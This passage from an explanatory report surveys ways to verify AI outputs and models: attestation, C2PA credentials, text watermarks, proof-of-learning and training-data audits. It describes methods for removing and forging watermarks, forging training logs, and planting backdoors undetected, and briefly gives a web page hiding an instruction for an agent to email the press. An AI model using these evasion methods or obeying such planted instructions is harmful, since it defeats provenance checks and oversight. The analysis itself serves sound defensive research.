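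Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no software update can change how its current chips encrypt memory. New chips could encrypt it differently, but Intel's announced plans seem to address other problems. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server chips and concentrate on TDX. Intel is adding protected connections to other devices and cryptography that should withstand quantum computers. Neither addition would by itself prevent a processor from accepting outdated data from memory. The older SGX had stronger protection for a small memory, but Chuang and colleagues say that solving the problem for large memories requires more research.

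### When the suspect owns the machine

In the email case, the strength of an attestation as evidence depends on where the provider's servers are. If the provider rents them from a large cloud company, it controls the software but can't get into the building, so it would need the cloud company's help to attach anything to the memory. The attestation is then good evidence if the lawyer suspects the provider of using a cheaper model and has no reason to suspect the cloud company. It is also good evidence if the lawyer suspects an outside hacker.

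If the provider has its own data centre, the lawyer learns much less. A provider willing to commit fraud needs to spend \$1,000 only once, because a key taken from one server can sign reports for all the others. Attestation would still expose a provider that accidentally served the wrong model, and deliberate cheating would require employees who know how to do it and keep quiet. But a forged report looks exactly like a genuine one, so the lawyer can't detect the fraud by examining the report.

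Some blockchain projects have responded by checking where a machine is, so that users accept attestations only from servers in a secure cloud facility or from individual chips on an approved list. This helps, but users must again trust the owner of the building, which the TEE was meant to make unnecessary. The largest AI companies increasingly run models in buildings they control, so somebody independent would have to guard or inspect their servers. Auditors who want to run their own tests inside a company's TEE would need the same safeguard.

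### Showing where an input came from

An attestation covers the program but not the data it read. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity from data integrity. Computational integrity means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. For outside data, data integrity means that the program fetched the input from the stated source.

Suppose the firm defends the email of 6 March by saying its agent had read on the client's website that the contract was now public. The page has since changed. The firm has a saved copy, but it could have edited that copy. It could also have forged a transcript of the TLS connection, because it holds the session keys.

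If the client's website had signed the page, the lawyer could check the signature. Few websites sign their pages, so researchers have looked for methods that require no change to the site. One method is to fetch the page with a program running in a TEE. The program checks the website's certificate, downloads the page and signs it together with the time. The lawyer then has to trust the chip, and the earlier problem returns if the firm owns the server.

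Another method, DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, needs no special hardware. A verifier helps set up the connection and holds a share of the key that authenticates the website's messages. The firm can't forge a page without that share, and it has to commit to what it received before the verifier reveals it. Afterwards the firm can prove that the page contained a certain sentence without disclosing the rest. A later reader such as the lawyer has to trust that the verifier didn't collude with the firm. The verifier also has to be involved from the start, so the firm can't produce such a proof for a page it already retrieved without one.

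A sensor can sign its readings if the manufacturer puts a secret key in it. If a thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator signed a temperature reading, the signature would show that the reading came from that thermometer and that nobody changed it on the way. The thermometer could still be faulty, or somebody could have moved it to a colder shelf.

Websites have the same problem. A hacker may have put the sentence about the contract on the client's site, or an employee may have posted it by mistake. A site can also show one page to the firm's agent and another to everyone else. Both pages would be authentic, and so would an instruction to email the press hidden in one of them. Comparing several sources helps only if they are independent, and three authenticated news sites may all have copied the same false press release.

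## Can text and images be traced to their source after they are published?

Suppose that by April, several websites have copies of the leaked document from the email case. One copy has an extra paragraph, and another comes with a photograph of a contract on somebody's desk. Proofs and attestations are little help to someone who finds a copy online, because they depend on records made when the model ran. That person doesn't have those records, so evidence of the origin has to accompany the content.

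The two main ways to trace published text and images are signed statements of origin, which the maker of a file attaches to it, and watermarks, which an AI provider hides in the words or pixels. A signed statement can contain a lot of detail and is hard to forge, but anyone can remove it. A watermark is harder to remove, but it usually shows little more than that a certain company's model was involved.

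### What a Content Credential contains

The main standard for signed statements comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, camera and media companies. It calls the statements Content Credentials. The technical name for one statement is a manifest, and it normally sits inside the image file. A manifest contains

- assertions, such as which device made the file, when, and what an editor changed, along with a hash of the image data
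- a claim, which lists the hashes of the assertions
- a digital signature on the claim, with a certificate that ties the signing key to a company or device.

A program called a validator recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest and refers to the old one by its hash. The photograph of the contract might have this history:

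| Manifest | Signer | Recorded action | Earlier manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera | Took the photo | None |
| 2 | Editing program | Cropped it | Hash of manifest 1 |
| 3 | AI image tool | Removed a coffee cup | Hash of manifest 2 |

This resembles the hash chain of an audit log, except that each entry has a different signer. It has the same weakness, since an editor can copy the pixels into a new file and start a new history that leaves out the coffee cup. The camera's hash also no longer matches the published picture after the crop, so a reader who can't get the original photo has to trust the editing program's record that it only cropped the picture.

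A misleading picture can also have a valid credential. If somebody photographs a screen showing a forged contract, the camera will correctly sign the photo as one it took.

Removing a credential takes no skill. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites discard metadata (information stored alongside the content) when they compress an upload. The resulting file looks like one that never had a credential. The standard's partial remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online database and find it through a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. These matches are approximate, so somebody still has to compare the picture with the original. Metadata can't be attached to text that people copy and paste.

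### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photos under the C2PA standard. Owners could request a certificate through Nikon's online service and load it onto the camera. Photographer Adam Horshack soon found that the camera's multiple-exposure feature would sign a picture taken by a different camera. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that he didn't have to break any cryptography to do this. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

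Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, so it could no longer issue new certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's service. Later that month, Nikon told customers it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension.

Revoking certificates didn't fully work because, PetaPixel reports, the available validators didn't check for revocation by default. Horshack's fakes still passed until he switched the check on. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn it on by default. The check exists and only needs to be adopted, but until validators do this, revoking a certificate has little effect on what readers see.

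Revocation also harmed honest photographers, whose genuine pictures lost their credentials along with the fakes. If a thief steals a signing key on a known date, trusted timestamps can show which signatures are older than the theft. Timestamps wouldn't have helped here, because the camera had the flaw from the first day.

### A watermark made of word choices

The best-known watermark for text comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the logits (scores) of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. Readers don't notice, because the lists change at every step and are unrelated to meaning.

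To test a text, the provider recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) notes, this doesn't require running the model. The test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is how many more green tokens there are than chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference.

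Suppose the leaked summary has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 140 of the tokens turn out to be green. Someone who had never seen the lists would have used about 100. So

*z* = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

Chance alone would produce a result this high about once in 130 million texts.

A common detection threshold is a *z*-score of 4. According to *REMARK-LLM* (2023), this corresponds to a false-alarm probability of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a university that checked a million essays written by people would expect to wrongly accuse about 30 writers. The real number may be higher. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the *z*-score is imprecise and leads to more false alarms than expected. Repetition is another problem, because ten copies of a phrase aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

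### Short and predictable text

If the summary had 20 tokens and 14 were green, the share would be the same, but *z* would fall to 1.8. About one in seventeen unmarked texts would score at least that high. With 70% green tokens, a text needs about 100 tokens to reach a *z* of 4. A stronger bonus makes more of the tokens green, so detection needs less text, but it also pushes the model towards worse words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* also reports an average *z* above 5 after 35 tokens with beam search, which compares several possible continuations and so can find ones with more green tokens.

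Predictable text carries little signal, whatever bonus the provider sets. If a green token and a red one are equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises the green token's chance from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a red token a 99.9% chance, as it might for the next word of a famous quotation, the same bonus raises the chance of a green token only from 0.1% to 0.7%, so the model will almost certainly still write the red one.

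This matters for the leaked document because a summary that mostly quotes the contract has few free choices in it. In the extreme case, where a question has only one correct answer in one correct format, no scheme can mark the answer without making it wrong.

### Watermarks that are undetectable without the key

A green list changes how often the model uses certain words, so someone who collects enough answers may notice the watermark. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir published a scheme that avoids this. They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no practical test can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one without the key, however many questions the tester asks. This property is called cryptographic undetectability.

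Their scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes the random numbers that the sampler uses to pick tokens. The sampler uses truly random numbers for the opening of each answer, then computes the rest from a secret key and that opening. The computed numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recompute them and see that the tokens fit them too well for chance.

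The weakness is that changing a word in the opening changes all the numbers. Christ and Gunn addressed this in 2024 with pseudorandom codes, which produce long strings of bits that look random but that someone with the key can recognise even after many of the bits have changed. The model follows such a string in its word choices wherever it has some freedom.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Let the key be a list of 1,000 small sets of positions in the string, and choose the string so that every set contains an even number of ones. In an unrelated string, about 500 of the sets would be even by chance. Now suppose each set has three positions and an editor flips one bit in ten at random. A set stays even if the editor flipped none of its bits or exactly two, which has a probability of

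0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.756

About 756 sets are therefore still even, far more than chance would produce. The real codes add noise and use larger sets, so nobody can work out the sets from the strings. Researchers have also used these codes for images, by hiding the string in the random noise that an image generator starts from.

### SynthID-Text

Google uses a different scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in October 2024. For each position, the software draws many candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. It scores the candidates using a secret key and the last few tokens, and the candidate with the higher score wins in each round. The detector recomputes the scores for the tokens in a text and checks whether they are unusually high.

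All the candidates come from the model, so the chosen word nearly always makes sense. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. But the scheme can barely watermark a word when the model is sure what comes next, because nearly all the candidates are the same.

SynthID-Text is simple and fast enough for a service with millions of users, but it lacks the cryptographic guarantee of the scheme by Christ and colleagues. The same few preceding tokens always give the same scores, so someone who asks the same question thousands of times could notice that certain words appear too often. According to Google's documentation, detection becomes much less reliable when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates a text.

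### Why a determined person can remove a watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that under two assumptions, no watermark can resist removal. The theorem holds for text and images, even if the attacker knows nothing about the scheme or its key.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original. The paper argues that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, so a model that can write a good answer can also grade one. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes, that a reasonable share of these preserve the answer's quality, and that a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

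The attacker makes small changes to the answer one at a time and undoes each one that lowers the quality. After enough steps, the answer is effectively a random choice from all the good answers. It no longer depends on the original answer, so it can't depend on the key either. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than to flag a text by someone who never used the model. To flag it, the provider would have to flag good answers in general, including human ones.

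The paper also tried this on real schemes, with answers of about 200 tokens from Llama 2 7B:

| Scheme | Average *z* before | Average *z* after |
|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with the preceding tokens | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| One fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Scheme that keeps the model's word probabilities | 3.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones. The model that made the changes was much weaker than Llama 2. GPT-4 found every text that model wrote on its own much worse, so the attacker hadn't just replaced the answer with another model's work. After the attack, the average detection scores were below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but some individual texts must still have scored above it. The attacker would have needed fewer changes at the stricter threshold of 4.

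How far the theorem applies depends mostly on the second assumption. The number of steps the attack needs grows with the time the changes take to mix the answers thoroughly, and nobody has measured this for realistic documents. The attacker also aims for an equally good answer, which may differ in meaning from the original. That is enough for a student who only needs an essay that gets the same grade, but someone who wants to pass on the leaked summary with every figure intact has to check the figures after each change and has fewer good versions to move between.

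The theorem also allows what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or replacing up to a tenth of the words. These can catch people who make no effort to hide the source, make cheating less convenient, and help AI companies keep generated text out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to shift further towards the attacker as models improve, because better models are also better at judging quality.

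Later work on images supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented UnMarker, which removes watermarks without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. After removal, none of the schemes they tested had a detection rate above 43%.

### Surviving edits or resisting forgery

People usually want a watermark to survive small edits, so that changing one word won't remove it. But then the slightly edited text will still carry the watermark, even though the model never wrote that exact text.

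Suppose the 200-token summary says "The client has not agreed to publication", and somebody deletes "not". In a green-list scheme where each list depends only on the preceding token, this removes one token and changes the list for the next. At worst, the edit loses two green tokens, leaving 138 out of 199, and *z* is still about 5.5. The detector still reports the provider's watermark, although the sentence now says the opposite of what the model wrote.

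Adding text works as well. If somebody appends a 100-token paragraph of their own, about 50 of its tokens will be green by chance. That makes 190 out of 300, so

*z* = (190 − 150) / √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.6

This is above the threshold, even though a third of the text is forged. A detector that reports which passages carry the signal would help identify the added paragraph, but not the deletion of the word "not".

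An attacker may also be able to put the mark on new content. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev reported that for less than \$50 they could learn enough about several text watermarks to imitate or remove them, with an average success rate above 80%. In 2025, Andreas Müller and colleagues showed that they needed only one marked image to forge some of the most robust image watermarks and transfer them to real photographs. Somebody could use this to discredit a genuine picture by making a detector report it as AI-generated.

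Forging a mark may do more harm in a dispute than removing one. If the firm's rival publishes a fake summary with the provider's mark on it, the provider's detector will identify the summary as the provider's. The provider can't easily prove that it didn't produce the summary, since whoever holds the secret key can mark any text.

### Letting anyone check

With most watermarks, the public has to trust whoever runs the detector. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who embed a digital signature in the text. The model writes an opening passage, and the provider signs a hash of it. The model then writes the rest in small pieces, generating candidates for each piece until the hash of one starts with the next bit of the signature, which takes two tries on average. Anyone can read the bits from the text and check the signature with the provider's public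 key.

Nobody can forge this mark for a new opening passage without the secret key. Deleting a "not" from the signed opening passage makes the check fail, but so does a copy editor's correction to a comma there. Error-correcting codes can protect the part that carries the signature against a few changes, but the signed passage has to stay the same.

The text must also be long. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so at one bit per four tokens it would need 2,048 tokens, about ten times the length of the summary. The signature also covers only the opening, so somebody could still quote that passage in a misleading article.

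A provider could use both a robust mark and a signature. The robust mark would indicate that the provider's model probably wrote much of a text, and the signature would establish that particular words are exactly as the model wrote them. If only the robust mark is present, someone may have changed the text. The attack by Zhang and colleagues would remove both marks, since their theorem also applies to publicly checkable schemes.

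A missing mark proves very little. The text may be too short or predictable to carry a detectable mark, a person may have written it, the model's provider may not use watermarks, or somebody may have removed the mark. Suppose half of all pictures on a website are AI-generated and 80% of those still have their marks. Then one in six of the unmarked pictures is AI-generated, so a missing mark is weak evidence that an ordinary picture is real. It is much weaker evidence for a picture that somebody had a reason to fake, because that person would have removed the mark.

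### What the law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of systems that were on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists exceptions for source code, translations, edits that don't change the meaning, and short outputs such as captions.

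The article doesn't specify a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up, does so for providers that choose to sign it. The code concludes that no single technique is good enough for most content, so signatories have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text in document files. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Text of more than 200 tokens must have a watermark, even though, according to the code, it may be less reliable than in very long text.

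Signatories must also offer a detector, normally free of charge. They may restrict the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results could mislead people. On request, the detector must provide a signed result with a hash of the content and the time. The client's lawyer could use this to show a court which text the detector had examined. Under the code, detectors that look for signs of AI without relying on a mark are considered too immature to meet the law's requirements.

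It is less clear how much legal protection the code gives. The European Commission says in a press release that following a code of practice provides legal certainty. But under the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider could therefore follow the code and still have to defend its marks if a regulator found that they didn't work.

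California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) says it applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool. National Law Review notes that the disclosure duties don't cover text, so the leaked summary would need no mark under this law. The penalty is \$5,000 per violation, according to a summary in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* that has not yet been validated.

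Later stages of the California law address some weaknesses of metadata. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, from January 2027 large online platforms must check for provenance data that follow a recognised standard, and from January 2028 makers of new cameras and other recording devices must give users the option of including a hidden disclosure. The Nikon case suggests that these measures will help only if platforms also check for revoked certificates.

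Models that people run on their own computers are the hardest to regulate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 50 also applies to open-source systems. But a text watermark is usually part of the sampler, and anyone who runs an open model can replace the sampler with one that doesn't add it. Building the watermark into the weights would make it harder to switch off, although further training might weaken it. For open-source systems, the code asks providers only to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata markings.

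## Can a model's training history be proved?

A model is a file too, and several companies may have copied and altered it before a customer uses it. Suppose the provider in the email case says that it downloaded an open model, fine-tuned it on a licensed collection of contracts, and never trained it on customers' documents. The client, whose papers have been going through the model for months, cares most about the last part. Checking the provider's statement means checking four claims:

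| Claim | What the evidence has to rule out |
|---|---|
| This file is the one the developer released | Somebody changed or swapped the file |
| It came from this training run | The developer made up the run |
| The run used this dataset | The run skipped some or all of the data |
| No training used that dataset | Any other training, at any time |

Each claim is harder to establish than the one above it. A signature can establish the first. The last is the hardest because the client needs to know that something never happened, and a record of what did happen doesn't prove that by itself.

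### Signatures and bills of materials

A developer can sign the hash of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the file can check that it matches what the developer signed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that researchers reported in February 2024 about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Signatures help users tell a known developer's model from an altered copy, but an attacker can still sign a malicious model under a new name. Cesarano and Monperrus also cite a study that found that models on Hugging Face rarely have signed records of their origin, so the main obstacle here is adoption.

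If the provider quantizes the model, it has to sign the new file and identify the original, because people may keep using the same name for both.

A bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product. For a model, it can name the base model, the datasets, the training code and the software, with a hash of each. If somebody later finds a fault in one component, users can check whether it went into their model. Such a list can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems depend on 11,508 other packages.

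Signing the list doesn't make it complete, and the signer may not know what is in the file. In early 2026, attackers broke into the system that builds LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. A signature from a hijacked build system is still valid, because that system normally makes the releases.

### Why rebuilding the model doesn't work

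An outsider can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the source code and comparing hashes. This check doesn't work for training, because the rounding differences that make a model's answers vary also affect its training. These differences build up over millions of steps, so even a faithful repeat of a training run produces different weights.

An intruder could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) while a developer is training a model. An auditor who repeats the training on a clean machine can't detect this by comparing the two models' hashes, because the hashes would differ even without an intruder.

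Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose verifying the process in parts. Cleaning the contracts, converting the file and quantizing the weights can give the same result every time, so an auditor can repeat these steps and compare hashes. Training needs other evidence, such as hardware attestation or a test of whether the weights fall within the range that honest runs produce. Neither exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs. This leaves much less to check, but training is the step where a backdoor or a secret dataset is most likely to enter.

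### Repeating short stretches of training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking the training step by repeating only small parts of it. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over ownership, in which a thief has copied a model's weights but can't show how they came about. In its simplest form, a training step is

*W*ₙ = *W*ₙ₋₁ − η*g*ₙ

where *W* stands for the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient *g* gives the direction in which changing the weights would most quickly increase the model's average error on a small batch of examples, so the step moves the other way.

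The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the settings, the examples in each batch and their hashes. A verifier loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next, and accepts the result if the recomputed weights are within a fixed distance of the saved ones. To save computing, the verifier repeats only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger needs bigger jumps than the small steps of honest training.

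The verifier also tests whether the first weights in the log look random, since a thief could otherwise claim that the stolen model's weights were a random initialization. On a small image classifier, the weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps.

Jia and colleagues also measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. The error for a single repeated step was about 0.001, but a repeat of all 78,000 steps ended 0.955 from the original, even with the same starting weights and batches. Forcing the software to do its arithmetic in a fixed order reduced the drift over the whole run to 0.569, but it lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with a larger network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that made training repeatable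 enough to replay, but an auditor who replays a whole run needs as much computing as the developer did.

### Why these logs can be forged

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log for a finished model would take at least as much computing as training it. Other researchers soon disputed this, but their forgery worked only if the saved checkpoints were far apart, which the verifier can forbid. All seven inventors of the method then helped write *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which presented forgeries that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computing that the earlier forgery did.

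The verifier has to tolerate some drift between an honest training step and its repetition, and a forger can hide false steps within that tolerance. Nobody understands the drift well enough to set a limit that accepts every honest step and rejects every false one. A forger who knows that the verifier repeats only the steps with the largest changes can also make sure those steps are genuine. Choosing steps at random would make this harder, but could miss a forgery confined to a few steps.

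The method also rests on an unproven assumption that someone who already has the final weights can't use them to build a valid log with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues show that proving this would require solving open problems in learning theory, though they hadn't found a practical attack that exploits it. They consider commitments a promising remedy. If the developer sends a witness a hash of each checkpoint during training, someone who later steals the weights can't produce an equally old record, but this doesn't protect against a dishonest developer.

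### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a dishonest developer who trains on one dataset, reports another, and can use any feasible amount of computing to support the deception. The verifier receives the data, the code and the saved checkpoints, and must keep them confidential.

Their first defence prevents the developer from choosing data afterwards to fit the checkpoints. The developer computes a seed

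*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), ..., H(*d*ₐ), *r*)

from the hashes of all *a* documents and a short random number *r*. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order in which training uses the documents. If the developer later changes one letter of one document, the order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints.

The second defence relies on models being slightly better at predicting text they have just trained on. For a document *d*, the verifier computes

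memorization = (average loss on documents held back from training) − (loss on *d*)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Memorization jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document, then slowly fades. If a reported batch of documents causes no jump, the model probably never trained on it.

The verifier can also estimate the largest share of the claimed training data that the developer could have skipped. The verifier first finds the level that the jumps for 10% of the held-back documents fall below. The jumps for about 10% of any secretly skipped documents should fall below it too. If the jumps for only 2% of the documents the developer claims to have used fall below that level, then at most about a fifth (2%/10%) of those documents can have been skipped.

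Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps while saving a checkpoint every 1,000.

| Cheat | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joining two different runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data reported before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memorization of the data reported for them |
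| Skipping data | Too many documents without a jump in memorization |
| Adding undisclosed data | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by repeating that stretch |

Checking 1% of the data was enough for the memorization tests. The new tests would take about 1.3% as much computing as the training, plus more to repeat any suspicious stretches of training.

The method is weakest at detecting undisclosed data. The verifier can't test for memorization of documents it has never seen, and the other checks can't detect a modest amount of data added in only a few stretches of training. Choi and colleagues say their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data, because nobody can hash that data in advance. The researchers describe the tests as an initial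 proposal without a proof of security, and expect others to look for attacks.

### Proving a result instead of a run

A developer that won't show anyone its weights or data could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof of training. Liang and colleagues published a system in October 2026 that proves a finished model's loss on text an auditor chooses, which is narrower than the "proof of training" described in the title. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't tune the model to the test. It then proves the loss using the sumcheck protocol and lookup tables.

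Such a proof could show that fine-tuning had an effect. In an earlier study that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A similar drop on contracts would suggest that the provider's model was trained on contracts, but training on a different collection might have produced the same drop.

The challenge text in their tests has 512 tokens, about a page. Proving the loss takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes under half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, on made-up data with the right dimensions, so they aren't timings of a complete proof for a real model.

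Proving the training itself is much further from being practical. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take half a year, and this estimate doesn't account for GPT-2 having twelve times as many parameters and processing almost half a million tokens per step. Balan and colleagues report that a faster system, zkDL, takes under a second per step for a simpler network of about the same size, with 64 examples per batch. But Llama 4 Maverick has about 40,000 times as many parameters as either network.

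### Recording fine-tuning with a security chip

Attestation requires fewer resources. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a demonstration by the AI-risk campaign group Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security. AICert uses a trusted platform module, a component in most servers that stores keys and signs measurements of the software.

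After the usual startup measurements, AICert has the module certify hashes of the training code, the data and the resulting weights together. This produces a bill of materials based on the machine's measurements instead of the developer's word. If the provider had fine-tuned its model this way, the client's lawyer could check which base model and dataset had produced the weights.

The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, using public data and machines rented in Microsoft's cloud. Nobody had independently audited it, and its developers hadn't tested how well it resists attack. It used a virtual module, which Microsoft's software provides, so the lawyer would also have to trust Microsoft.

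Aguirre and Millet overstate what the certificate can prove when they write that a verifier could use it to confirm that the fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. The certificate contains only a hash of the data, so somebody still has to obtain the documents and look through them, and Aguirre and Millet admit that the system doesn't detect poisoned data or models. The certificate also doesn't cover how the base model was made.

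### Why non-use is so hard to prove

A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Take a model with a single weight of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1. If two examples have gradients of 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the new weight is 4.8. Two examples that each have a gradient of 2 also give 4.8. Someone who has only the weight can't tell which pair the developer used, for the same reason that Zhao's verifier can't distinguish two histories that leave the same log.

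An exact match is very unlikely in a model with billions of weights, but a verifier who allows for drift will accept an approximate one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid proof-of-learning log without requiring it to be the only one that fits. A provider that trained on the client's papers might therefore produce a second valid log that omits them. Choi and colleagues report that other researchers have forged logs in this way for small networks. Fixing the order of the data with a hash blocks those forgeries, but a provider could still have added the papers to the run without listing them.

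The client can at least test whether the model was trained on the client's own documents. A membership test compares the model's loss on a document with its loss on similar documents that it can't have seen. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the document. If the model is secret, the provider could use the system by Liang and colleagues to prove the loss.

Even a correctly measured loss is weak evidence of whether a model was trained on a particular document. A contract full of standard clauses is easy to predict, and the model may have been trained on the same clauses in other documents, so a low loss doesn't prove that the contract was in the training data. A high loss doesn't prove that the provider left it out, since memorization fades as training continues.

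Testing many documents helps somewhat. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of unseen documents, and the client runs it on 1,000 documents. It should flag about 50 even if the provider used none of them. If it flags 80, that is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But this calculation assumes the documents are independent, and contracts from one client probably share a lot of wording. The client also wouldn't know which of the 80 the provider had used.

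Planted text gives better evidence. Balan and colleagues describe vTune, in which a customer who pays for fine-tuning adds examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, then checks the model's answers for it. The client could similarly put a random phrase into its papers, because a model that hasn't seen the phrase is very unlikely to complete it by luck. But if the model can't complete the phrase, the provider may still have used the papers.

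Dates can sometimes rule out a document as training data. A model whose hash a witness received in January can't have trained on a document written in February. If the open model is older than the client's papers, and an attested fine-tuning run turned it into the version now in use, the lawyer only has to search the fine-tuning data. Rewritten copies of the papers could still be hard to find, and the provider might have generated some of the data with another model trained on the papers.

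Without such timing, the provider would need to prove the whole training run on a committed dataset and then search that dataset. ZKAudit does this for small networks, and Balan and colleagues give a cost of \$108 for a copyright audit. Proving the training run is still too expensive for large language models.

### What it means to unlearn a document

Suppose the provider admits that it used the papers and promises to remove their influence. Data protection law can require this removal, which researchers call unlearning. The natural goal is a model that could have come from training without the papers. But the provider might claim to meet this goal without changing the weights, by producing a log that omits the papers and leads to the same weights within the tolerance, and then saying that there was nothing to remove.

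*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses a deliberately simple "proof of unlearning", built on proof-of-learning logs, to show that unlearning isn't always well defined. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the provider followed a particular procedure. For example, the provider could retrain without the papers from the last checkpoint before they entered the training data. An auditor could then check the new run with the methods above, though their weaknesses would still apply. The provider could also keep a copy of the old weights, and examining the new weights wouldn't reveal it.

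### Working out which model came from which

A developer who suspects that a rival's model is a modified copy of its own can measure the distance between the two models' weights, if it can get the rival's. Light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so two models that are much closer than independently trained models would be probably have a common ancestor. The distance doesn't show which model came first, but dated commitments to the weights could.

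A large distance between two models' weights proves less than a small one. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, two runs with the same start and the same data ended almost as far apart as unrelated models. A thief can also reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the model does, so the copied weights look different from the originals until someone undoes the reordering. A developer can also train a new model to imitate another's answers (distillation). The two models then needn't share any weights, and the only sign of copying may be that they write similarly, which could also come from similar training data.

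Records can show more about a model's history than its weights do, but that history is complicated. A distilled model derives from both its teacher and the dataset of answers it imitated, and a merged model combines the weights of several others. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the standard formats for recording how software was built can't represent such histories properly because they assume a single parent and a repeatable process.

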